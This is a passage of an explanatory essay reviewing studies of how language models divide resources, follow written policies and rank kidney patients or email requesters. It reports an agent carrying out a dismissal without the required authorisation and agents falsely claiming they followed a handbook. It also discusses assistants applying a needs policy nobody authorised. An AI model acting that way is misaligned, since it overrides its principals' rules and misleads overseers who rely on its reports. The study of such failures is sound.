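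Some models did much better when they chose a division from a menu instead of composing one. When asked to pick the fairest of four or five options, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Both had rarely produced an equal division unaided, so they probably struggled mainly to find it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 chose the equal option less than 2% of the time. On another menu, where every option was unequal, Gemini chose the most unequal option in 93% of its answers, and GPT-4o chose the least unequal in 89%.

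The menu prompts asked for the fairest option without defining fairness, so they show what each model treats as fair more than whether it follows a given rule. They still suggest that an institution wanting a model's help in dividing resources could have software generate the possible divisions and let the model comment on them.

### Maximum Nash welfare

Software can also choose the division. The maximum Nash welfare algorithm picks the one with the largest product of everyone's values. For Ann and Ben, the division with the largest total has a product of 3 × 11 = 33. The algorithm instead picks the division worth 6 to each, because its product of 36 is the highest possible. Multiplying favours balance because a small share lowers the product and a share worth nothing reduces it to zero.

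The algorithm does not always remove envy, because that can be impossible with indivisible items. It guarantees a weaker condition, envy-freeness up to one item, under which removing one item from the envied share would end any envy. This condition is weak enough that even the largest-total division meets it in this example, because Ann would stop envying Ben if he lost the first item.

In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah compared the maximum Nash welfare algorithm with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used randomly generated cases and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website where people enter how much they value each item and get a proposed division. The algorithm beat the models on all three measures: envy-freeness up to one item, the product of the values people received, and the total of those values.

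The comparison favoured the algorithm, which maximises the product by definition and provably meets the envy condition. A more informative comparison is with simple turn-taking, in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. If Ann picks first, she gets a share worth 7 and Ben gets one worth 5. On the larger random cases, GPT-4o and Gemini did worse than turn-taking on every measure. Claude achieved a higher total but did worse on the other two measures.

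Naming a goal in the prompt barely helped. Gemini did no better on any measure when told to pursue that measure than when told simply to be fair. GPT-4o produced envy less often when told to avoid it, but the total value of its divisions fell significantly. When told to maximise total value, Claude raised it slightly from about 99% of the maximum, but its divisions became less fair.

These results exaggerate how bad models are at the task. The prompts forbade written reasoning, so each model had to produce the whole division in one go, and Cookson and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because of the cost. Hosseini and Khanna let their models reason in writing and still saw many failures, but they tested models of the same generation. A current model that can write and run a short program should have no difficulty dividing three items between two people. Miscalculation was a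 real problem in 2024, but it is the problem that has shrunk most since then.

### Obeying a long written policy

Newer tests give the model a way to run calculations and a much longer rule to follow. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents (models that act through software tools) 65 office tasks in fictional companies. The prompts were brief, such as a request to deal with the day's emails according to the handbook. The handbook was 20 to 124 pages long, and every task had its own version with altered thresholds and named authorities, so an agent could not rely on having seen the rules before. The agents could run Python and use email, calendars and other services.

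An automatic check then tested an average of 12.7 conditions per task, covering what the agent had to do and what it must not do. A run passed only if it met every condition. As of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate at 36.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 23.5%, and most leading models were below 25%.

An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition, so its pass rate is lower than its success rate on most single conditions. If the conditions were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would pass only about 36% of tasks. Allowing a single failure raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. But Panavas and colleagues note that the missed condition was often an important safeguard, such as an approval or an order to stop.

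The researchers' examples of failed runs are more useful here than the scores because they show where the agents went wrong. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run the researchers examined. In one of these runs, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway. This is the clearest case of overriding a rule in any of these studies. A similar situation could arise in rationing if a shelter had a rule to give beds to those with the highest need first, and a senior manager emailed to ask for a bed for a particular family.

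In other runs the agent got the facts wrong. One handbook required a manager's approval for items over $5,000, and the approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted it, but mixed up the accounts in its reasoning, mistook the analyst for the finance controller, and cleared the item. In a medical task, the handbook ruled out lab results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request with a result one day too old. It had not opened the file, but the date was in the file's name.

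Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. An institution therefore could not audit a model's ranking by asking the model whether it had followed the rule.

None of the failures that Panavas and colleagues describe in detail is an arithmetic error. They do not report how many failures came from overriding a rule and how many from misreading a fact. Increasing the amount of reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Opus 4.8's score by three points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

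The scores may already be out of date. Surge AI, which built the benchmark, reports on its *DAYJOB* page that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% on a separate test of reading specialised charts, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71%. A priority rule is also usually much shorter than a company handbook, so models may well follow "highest need first" more reliably than 100 pages of procedure.

### When the rule has no single answer

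Models sometimes appear to disobey a rule because the rule was written unclearly. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) re-examined τ²-bench, a popular test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. It does not say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused, and the benchmark marked one of the two readings as wrong.

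Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps of this kind. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% on the rest. For two other models from 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, the difference was only about five points. Every model was also less consistent across repeated runs of the ambiguous tasks than of the others. The benchmark's maintainers later revised these tasks individually without changing the policy, and they gave opposite answers to two tasks that depended on the same clause.

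Short priority rules have such gaps too. If the shelter finds a third bed and allocates by greatest benefit, D and E get the first two beds, and A and C tie for the third because a bed would cut each one's risk by 10 points. A model that picks C because C is needier has not broken the rule. A fair test of conflict cases has to leave out pairs like this or state a tie-breaker.

Tests that check only the result can also count lucky answers as obedience. *Policy Loopholes* criticises benchmarks that compare an agent's result with a single approved one. The newer *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer records. It scores policy compliance separately from the outcome and the steps the agent took, and a run succeeds only if it passes every check that applies.

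### Letting code apply the rule

If models can read files but do not reliably apply rules, an institution can have the model extract the facts from each file and an ordinary program compute the order. In the shelter, the model would fill in a need score and a predicted cut in risk (the benefit) for each household, and a few lines of code would calculate 3 × need + benefit and sort the results. A tested program would apply the formula correctly each time, and only the scores and the formula would determine where it ranks C.

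Several of these studies offer some support for this approach, though none tests this exact arrangement on rationing. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a model could use context to prepare the problem, for example by spotting a probable data-entry error, before an algorithm divides the resources. Panavas and colleagues recommend software that blocks forbidden actions, but did not test it on their tasks. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared designs in 703 customer-support conversations. With a design that explicitly modelled control by the policy, agents kept to the policy significantly better than with a fixed prompt, and the small GPT-4o-mini could outperform the more capable GPT-4o.

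Cao's comparison of the airline and the shop also offers some support. The shop's policy also had two gaps, but they did no harm because the software refused any second change to an order, however the agent interpreted the policy. The airline's software did not check whether a passenger was entitled to cancel or to receive compensation, so enforcing those rules was left to the agent. The shop's rules were also much simpler, and Cao acknowledges that two examples cannot separate the effect of simple rules from that of strict software.

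Simplicity matters because somebody has to turn the rule into code, which is easy for a points formula and hard for a policy full of exceptions. The code also has to settle cases that a written rule can leave open, such as ties. A program that sorts households by benefit will usually leave tied households in the order it received them, so A would get the third bed ahead of C because it came earlier in the file, even though nobody had chosen that tiebreak. The code also has to be updated when the rule changes. In one of the handbook tasks, the procedure had been amended by email, so a program written from the handbook would get the task wrong, but an agent that read the email could get it right.

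Dividing the work does not prevent misreading. If the model enters E's 40 points as 4, E's score drops from 58 to 22 and the bed goes to C, just as if the model had overridden the rule. But the mistake is a wrong number in a named field, so E can dispute it, as E could under any written formula.

The arrangement is weakest where the "fact" the model supplies is a judgement. Under the Emergency Severity Index, for example, a model biased towards certain patients could overestimate how many kinds of resource they will need, and the code would then apply the rule correctly to a biased estimate.

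## Which patients models put first when no rule is given

Two studies from 2026 measured models' default priorities by asking which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Their results seem to contradict each other, since models almost never left the choice to chance in one study but usually did in the other.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models questions that other researchers had asked people. Each question described two patients and one kidney. According to the instructions, the transplant almost always succeeds, and the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

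The models, from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The people they were compared with were survey participants "with no specified medical training", according to Fetzer's Penn State University announcement, *Who gets the kidney?* (2026). But Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) presented the result as a disagreement between AI and human doctors.

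### Age, drinking and dependants

Fourteen of the questions came from a survey of about 120 online workers in the United States, reported in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). Each question described two patients by age (18, 32, 55 or 90), alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (0, 1 or 2) and number of child dependants (0, 1 or 2). The patients differed in only one attribute in nine of the questions, and in two or three in the other five. Each model answered the whole set 60 times and could see its earlier answers within each set.

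When only age differed, the models generally chose the younger patient, and when only drinking differed, they chose the lighter drinker. Most people did the same. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models also chose the patient with more dependants, as most people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, it chose the patient with one dependant over the patient with two in 92% of runs.

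The models also differed in how they weighed dependants against age. One pair consisted of an 18-year-old with no dependants and a 32-year-old with two, and neither patient drank. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in 97% of runs.

People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers. Each model was compared with its own usual answer instead, and the models departed from it in only 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of their answers. A model with a low figure answered consistently but may still have disagreed with most people.

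One model asked 60 times is also likely to vary less than 60 people asked once each. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because an institution would use the same model for all its patients. If one transplant committee turns a patient down, another might accept her, but a model that every hospital used would turn her down everywhere. A written rule is just as uniform, though, and uniformity is a fault only if the underlying priorities are bad.

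### One attribute above the rest

Dickerson and colleagues tested how models weigh patient attributes against each other, using 28 comparisons from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The comparisons covered every pair of the eight resulting profiles. The researchers had answers from 289 people and ran each model 30 times, then ranked the profiles by the share of comparisons each one won.

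People and models all ranked the two young light drinkers highest and the two old heavy drinkers lowest, but they differed over the four profiles in between. People gave age more weight than drinking, as did both DeepSeek models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five models gave drinking more weight than age, though Gemma 3 did so only narrowly.

The table gives win rates, in per cent, for three models, along with the rates that would result from strictly ranking the profiles by age first or by drinking first. The rows follow the order in which people ranked the profiles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked them in the same order.

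| Patient | Strict order, age first | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Strict order, drinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 86 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 71 | 72 | 61 | 43 | 43 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 43 | 47 | 58 | 68 | 71 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 57 | 53 | 46 | 34 | 29 |
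| 70, light drinker, cancer | 29 | 31 | 41 | 51 | 57 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 14 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

A strict order works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. If age comes first, a younger patient always ranks above an older one, and drinking and health matter only between patients of the same age. Philosophers and economists call this a lexicographic order, and many of them object to it because it rules out trade-offs.

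People ranked a young heavy drinker above an old light drinker of equal health, but they ranked a healthy old light drinker above a young heavy drinker with cancer. For them, youth outweighed heavy drinking alone but not heavy drinking and cancer together. The DeepSeek models ranked the young heavy drinker with cancer above the healthy old light drinker, so for them youth outweighed both disadvantages combined.

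Dickerson and colleagues say that both DeepSeek models favour the younger patient regardless of anything else, and that Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favour the lighter drinker. The eight profiles can't establish this, because they include only one age gap, of 40 years, and only one gap in drinking. A model that gave age a very heavy weight would rank these profiles the same way as a model that always put age first. Their choices would differ if the age gap were small. A model that always put age first would give the kidney to a 69-year-old heavy drinker with cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks.

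The fourteen earlier pairs partly test the claim that the models make no trade-offs, and the choices of three of the four models contradict it. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash supposedly put drinking first, yet in every run they chose a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day over a 90-year-old who had none. DeepSeek R1 supposedly put age first, yet it chose the 32-year-old with two dependants over the 18-year-old in 35% of runs. These models therefore do make trade-offs when the gaps between patients are different, although they rely on one attribute much more than people do.

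The attribute that mattered most also depended on how the researchers asked. When they presented each pair in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the most weight to age instead of drinking.

### Contested cases

A third set of questions came from Boerstler and colleagues, who designed some of their cases to make people disagree. The patient descriptions were longer, and one version listed serious crimes, child dependants, alcoholic drinks per day and the decades of life a transplant would add. Another listed years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and weight.

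In pairs where one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and the models agreed with them. In several of the contested pairs, though, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. Models often did not let child dependants or lighter drinking make up for a record of serious crime, even where people did. They also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and future working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

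As a default, ranking patients by the years of life they would gain is easier to defend than ranking them by their future working hours, because years gained are a measure of benefit. Counting working hours means judging patients by their social usefulness, as the Seattle dialysis committees did.

### Offering a coin flip

McElfresh and colleagues divided their participants into two groups. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). The less popular patient in each pair received 17% of answers in the first group and 8% in the second, a proportionally larger drop than the more popular patient's, from 83% to 62%. Some of the disagreement in the first group therefore probably came from people who would have preferred not to choose.

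People sometimes chose to flip a coin even when the patients differed. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they had that option.

Dickerson and colleagues let the models flip a coin to choose between patients, as people could, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still far less often than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing. A model could say that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that it needed more information. Models rarely picked any of these. Training smaller models on people's choices made them flip more often, though often for the wrong pairs of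 patients.

How much this matters depends on why people flip a coin. Hosseini suggests in the Penn State announcement that they may not want to be the ones who decide. If so, it matters little that a model doesn't copy them, since someone still has to decide. But if people flip because they think one drink a week is too small a difference to decide who lives, a model that picks the lighter drinker every time is making a mistake that they avoid.

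### Patients who contributed to their illness

In August 2026, three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, reported in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that the models they tested mostly did leave the choice to chance. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Eight of the models date from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

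The researchers adapted short cases from an earlier survey of people. In each one, two patients need a kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habit, while patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, any of which can contribute to kidney failure. In the first set of cases, A gets the kidney because of B's habit. The model then rates from 1 to 5 how far B is responsible for the habit, for the organ failure and for not getting the transplant.

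Models and people held B about equally responsible for the habit, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42. Models that used reasoning also matched people on B's responsibility for the organ failure and for missing out on the transplant. Without reasoning, models held B somewhat less responsible than people did for both the organ failure (3.66 against 3.94) and missing out on the transplant (3.23 against 3.56). Models and people both judged B less harshly if B had quit the habit after the diagnosis.

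In the second set of cases, the model had to choose A, choose B or decide randomly. In every case, B had given up the habit, and B's doctor thought a relapse unlikely and expected B to recover as well and live as long as A. People chose A in 67.6% of answers and B in 3.2%, which leaves about 29% for the random option. Models chose the random option in 82.6% of answers. They chose A in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% of answers without it.

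A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of answers, though hardly any people chose B.

Models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of B's habit, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a gap between judgement and consequence, because models judge B responsible but don't count this against B when they allocate the kidney.

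The best evidence for the gap in this second set comes from cases in which B knew the risk. Models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 out of 7 on average in those cases, close to people's rating, but still chose A in only 24.2% of answers. Across the whole set, models' average rating was 3.89 and people's was 5.17, which makes it less surprising that models don't penalise B. But much of that difference comes from cases in which B had no easy way to find out the risk, where models' average fell to 2.08 while people's barely changed.

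In the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, turning it on raised the average rating of B's responsibility for missing out on the kidney by 0.56 points out of 5, yet it also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of the increase in random choices came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's choices of A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time even without reasoning, so their share could not fall much further.

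Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasons that five configurations wrote down. In 279 answers, the model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, and 97% of these answers acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This is consistent with a principled refusal, but stated reasons are weak evidence for one. The reasons were also sorted by keyword, and the GPT models supplied only explanations written for the reader.

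They doubt that the pattern is just a side effect of training models to avoid anything that looks discriminatory, because the models rate blame-based allocation as unfair rather than avoiding the question. But training could produce both the fairness rating and the choice.

### Why the two results differ

People left the choice to chance about equally often in both studies, while models hardly ever did in the first study but did more than 80% of the time in the second. The studies differ in many ways.

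| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2026 |
| Difference between patients | Age, drinks per day, dependants | One unhealthy habit, now given up |
| Link between habit and illness | Not mentioned | Habit can lead to kidney failure |
| Patients' prospects after transplant | Not compared | Stated to be the same |
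| Third option | "Flip a coin" | "Decide Randomly" |
| Other questions about the case | None | Four, on fairness, responsibility and fault |
| People choosing chance | 30% | About 29% |
| Models choosing chance | Rarely | 82.6% |

Hosseini and colleagues tested two of these differences, and neither explains much. They repeated the decision with five models and reworded the third option. Models chose it in 79.3% of answers when it said "decide randomly", 73.5% when it said "flip a coin", and 59.1% when it said "decline to choose". They also asked all the models each question in a separate conversation, without the questions about fairness and responsibility. Random choices fell from 83% to 64%, still a majority.

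The paper's own explanation is that models choose readily when patients differ in something that commonly counts, such as age or dependants, and turn to chance when the only difference is blame. This is a conjecture, because its experiments did not vary the attributes while keeping everything else the same. It also fits poorly with three of the fourteen earlier pairs, in which the patients differed only in how much they drank and the models still rarely flipped the coin.

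The explanation could still be right if the models treated drinking in those pairs as a medical fact. The question didn't state that the two patients would do equally well, so the lighter drinker might have seemed likely to do better. In that case, the sentence about equal prospects could account for most of the effect.

A test with hip replacements offers a little support. Smoking doesn't cause the hip disease in this test, but it makes infection after surgery more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of its answers, although it had always chosen at random in the kidney and lung cases. Across all models, however, the non-smoker was chosen in only 23% of hip answers, compared with 16% of kidney answers, and the difference between the medical settings was not statistically significant.

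The newer models may also have different defaults. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and it was the model most sensitive to the wording of the third option. Still, some older models did flip coins when Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 always flipped for one.

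In fresh conversations, models therefore used chance slightly more often in the study where it had been rare, and less often in the study where it had been common. One possible reason is that models tend to repeat their earlier choices within a conversation. If so, both studies' main results are somewhat exaggerated, but nobody has tested this explanation.

A crossed experiment could separate the remaining explanations. It would give older and newer models pairs of patients who differ only in drinking or only in dependants. Half the questions would state that both patients have the same prospects. Age would not work as the difference between patients, because an 18-year-old and a 55-year-old can't plausibly have the same life expectancy. The third option would always have the same wording, and every question would start a new conversation.

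If the sentence about prospects explains the difference, adding it should make models of both generations flip a coin between patients who differ in drinking. If models avoid deciding by blame in particular, the same sentence should have little effect on pairs who differ in dependants. If the models themselves differ, the newer ones should use chance more often than the older ones on identical questions.

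### Whether blame should count

Most of the people surveyed penalised patient B. Whether it is a fault for a model not to do so depends partly on whether the majority is right.

The argument for considering blame is that when two patients need the same kidney, one must lose out, and it seems fairer for that to be the one who knowingly risked their health. A lottery would give the other patient, who took no such risk, only an even chance of survival. Shaw's *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* connects such views with luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities due purely to luck are unjust but those that reflect choices people are responsible for can be justified. Shaw also notes that Britain's National Health Service increasingly restricts treatment for some patients with unhealthy habits.

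Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler made the best-known version of this argument in 1991, when they wrote that it may be fair to give patients with alcohol-related liver failure lower priority for a transplant. As *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) points out, patients with liver failure die without a transplant, whereas dialysis can keep kidney patients alive for some time. The invented kidney cases are closer to the liver problem than to ordinary kidney allocation, because in them the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year.

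One argument against giving lower priority to patients who caused their illness is that doctors would have to blame them, which conflicts with the ethical basis of the doctor-patient relationship. *Ethics of making patients responsible* distinguishes blaming patients from giving them responsibility for a task, such as following a doctor's advice. Doctors routinely give patients this kind of responsibility without blaming them when they fail, and the article argues that this is both ethical and good for treatment.

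A real doctor would also have to find out what B knew and when B stopped, which the invented cases state outright, and patients would have a reason to lie. Models give weight to what B knew, which seems sensible because people in some communities have much less access to accurate health information than others. Yet most people surveyed gave B's knowledge little weight.

Some philosophers take the middle position that responsibility may affect who gets treatment, but not if this would leave the responsible person below some minimum level of health (discussed in *From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility*). This works well for a minor operation but gives less guidance when there is one kidney, because whoever doesn't get it will fall below the minimum, and A has as strong a claim to protection as B.

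The survey's 67.6% majority is also less firm than it looks, since people's average rating of whether deciding by B's habit would be unfair was 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. On the learned-preference view, a model that chooses at random in 82.6% of cases still misrepresents the public, and a doctor who sees it agree that B is responsible may wrongly expect its recommendation to reflect that. But the American system for allocating kidneys relies mainly on biological facts and administrative ones such as waiting time, so ignoring a habit that no longer affects the outcome is closer to existing practice than the majority's choice is.

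A hospital could therefore reasonably accept a model's advice to hold a lottery between A and B, as long as it ran the draw itself, because models are poor at choosing at random. The defaults that Dickerson and colleagues found in GPT-4o would be much harder to defend. The model tended to favour a 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker when it had access to its earlier answers, and the 30-year-old when it did not.

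## How models weigh need, status and efficiency outside medicine

The kidney studies gave models some facts about each patient's health. In their study of emailed requests to a professor, AlDahoul and colleagues told the models little about the requesters except which country they came from, so the choices depended largely on what a model associates with that country's name.

The researchers used a published list to pair each of 32 Global North countries with each of 80 Global South countries. Every pair appeared in both orders, for all three resources (article, dataset and CV) and at four academic ranks, for a total of 307,200 prompts across the five models. The requesters in each pair had the same rank and were equally polite. The prompt told the model to avoid arbitrary decisions, which discouraged random choices and left country as the only difference on which to base a decision.

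The table shows the preferences that did not appear in the pilot because its requests were separate. It also gives the researchers' estimate of how often each model would choose the Global South requester if both countries were equally rich.

| Model | Chose the Global South requester | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
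| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11% |

### Poverty or region

The list's Global South includes both Ethiopia and Qatar, so the researchers could use each country's 2023 GDP per person to check whether models were responding to region or to poverty. For the three large models (Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o), a tenfold rise in the Global South country's GDP per person cut the odds of choosing its requester by a factor of nine or ten. If a model chose a requester from one Global South country 80% of the time, it would choose a requester from another that was ten times richer about 30% of the time against the same rival.

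When the two countries had equal incomes, Claude showed no preference for the Global South, Gemini showed a weak one, and GPT-4o leaned towards the Global North. In the 6.3% of pairs where the Global South country was richer, the three models chose its requester only 38–44% of the time. The models therefore seem to respond mainly to national poverty, or to something that goes with it, such as a shortage of journal subscriptions, rather than to the region itself.

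Income had little effect on the two small models. Llama's rate dropped less than the table suggests, because the two columns average the two listing orders differently. Its overall rate is 21% when calculated by a method closer to the second column's. Both small models tended to cite the academic strength of developed countries to explain their choices, but every model had to state its decision before its analysis, so the explanations may not reflect how the models chose.

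*Utility Engineering* (2025) found earlier signs that GPT-4o weighs people by country. It estimated how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another, and found that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The model therefore also valued lives more in poorer countries, but three countries are too few to show that income is the reason.

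People may show the opposite preference. AlDahoul and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who sent real emails and found that requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive a paywalled article than those with German names. The small models are closer to this pattern, although Ibrahim and colleagues measured replies to separate emails and did not force anyone to choose between requesters.

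The study can't show that larger size makes models more generous to poor countries, because the models also differ in other ways. The three large models are proprietary and have had extensive safety training, while the two small ones are open and have probably had less. Their training data also differ. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare several sizes of one model family, and the same model before and after safety training. The difference between large and small models matters in practice because small models can run on a phone or laptop, which makes them an obvious choice for a private email assistant.

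### Academic rank, refusals and listing order

In a second experiment, an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, all from the same country, asked for the same resource. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so more than 93% of the time for each resource. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets but the tenured professor for CVs. Llama chose the PhD candidate in 98.8% of article requests but only 39.8% of CV requests. Gemma usually chose the postdoctoral researcher for CVs, and its other choices changed with the order in which the requesters were listed.

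The prompt's wording may have helped the PhD candidates. It said they were conducting dissertation research but gave no purpose for the postdoctoral researcher or the professor, and models mentioned the dissertation in 89% of their explanations for choosing the PhD candidate. A stated purpose can't be the whole explanation, because the undergraduate also had one (a capstone project) and models rarely chose the undergraduate. In 353 of the 355 cases where they did, the undergraduate was first on the list.

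Llama had the largest order effect in the comparison of countries. For paywalled articles, it chose the Global South requester in 6.5–13.9% of cases, depending on rank, when that person came second, and in 71.1–86.5% when that person came first. Testing only one order would have shown a strong bias for or against the Global South requester, depending on the order used. Averaged over both orders, Llama chose the Global South requester in 44% of article requests. The average is useful for measuring bias, but each requester's chances still depend on whose email comes first.

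Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of its answers, typically replying "Neither" and explaining that a choice based only on nationality would be discriminatory, but it made such a choice in nearly all the others. It declined in 5.7% of cases when the Global North requester came first and 1.0% when the Global South requester did.

### Bias, fairness or an unauthorised policy

AlDahoul and colleagues call the large models' preference a "pro-equity bias", using "bias" to mean any systematic preference based on a requester's group. They accept that need can be a defensible tiebreaker between identical requests. Whether the preference is a fault depends on which rule the professor should follow.

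If nationality should never count, the two requests are equal, and the professor should choose by lottery or order of arrival. By this rule, all five models are biased, and Claude's refusals are its best answers. Larrey's ban on considering rank was a similar rule.

If the neediest requester should come first, favouring Ethiopia over Norway is fair to the extent that national income indicates personal need. National income is a crude guide, since a student in Addis Ababa may have good journal access through a university library, while an independent researcher in Oslo may have none. But the prompt gave no personal information, and using a crude guide may be better than ignoring need. By this rule, the small models' choices are wrong, and so are GPT-4o's when it tends to favour the Global North at equal incomes.

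The preference could also be an unauthorised policy, since the professor never asked for a needs test. A professor who privately favours poorer countries affects one inbox, but a popular email assistant with the same habit would turn away people from rich countries in many inboxes, though none of the professors had decided on it. This objection is about who chose the rule, so it would hold even if the model judged need perfectly. It applies equally to a lottery that the professor did not choose, so the natural remedy is for the assistant to ask the professor.

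More detailed prompts could show which rule a model follows most closely. If the prompt added that the requester from the poorer country already had the article through her library, a model that chose by need should switch to the other person, while a model that simply favoured poor countries should not. If the professor asked for first come, first served, neither country nor need should affect the choice. AlDahoul and colleagues propose similar tests, with criteria such as the intended use of the data.

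### Sharing out work

Models in the email study have to guess at need from a country's name, but in the Social Welfare Function benchmark the allocating model can use each recipient's record. Shi and colleagues published the benchmark in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with results for 20 models from 2025.

The prompt casts the model as the mayor of a small town who must share out work "fairly and efficiently". A recipient earns a commission for each task it receives, even if the task fails. Each of the 63 runs has 50 tasks but takes about 100 decisions, because the mayor can reassign failed tasks.

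Shi and colleagues score each run by multiplying efficiency (successes per unit of computing cost) by fairness, which they define as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. They calculate the coefficient as the average difference in task counts across all pairs of recipients, divided by twice the average count. If *m* of the twelve recipients share all the tasks equally and the others get none, fairness is *m*/12. GPT-5's fairness score of 0.415 is therefore close to the score for dividing all the tasks equally among five recipients and giving the other seven none.

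The table compares some of the models with simple rules that don't use a language model. The fairness-first rule gives each task to the recipient who has had the fewest so far, and the efficiency-first rule picks from the recipients with the best returns so far.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
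| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness-first and efficiency-first rules outscored all 20. Every model also shared the work less equally than random choice did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning they put total output ahead of equality. Hosseini and Khanna found a similar preference for the largest total when they gave models no fairness goal.

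The results fit that description only partly, because a consistent utilitarian would have got more output in return for the inequality. The most efficient model reached 69.46, little more than half the efficiency-first rule's figure, and Grok 4 did worse than the fairness-first rule on both measures.

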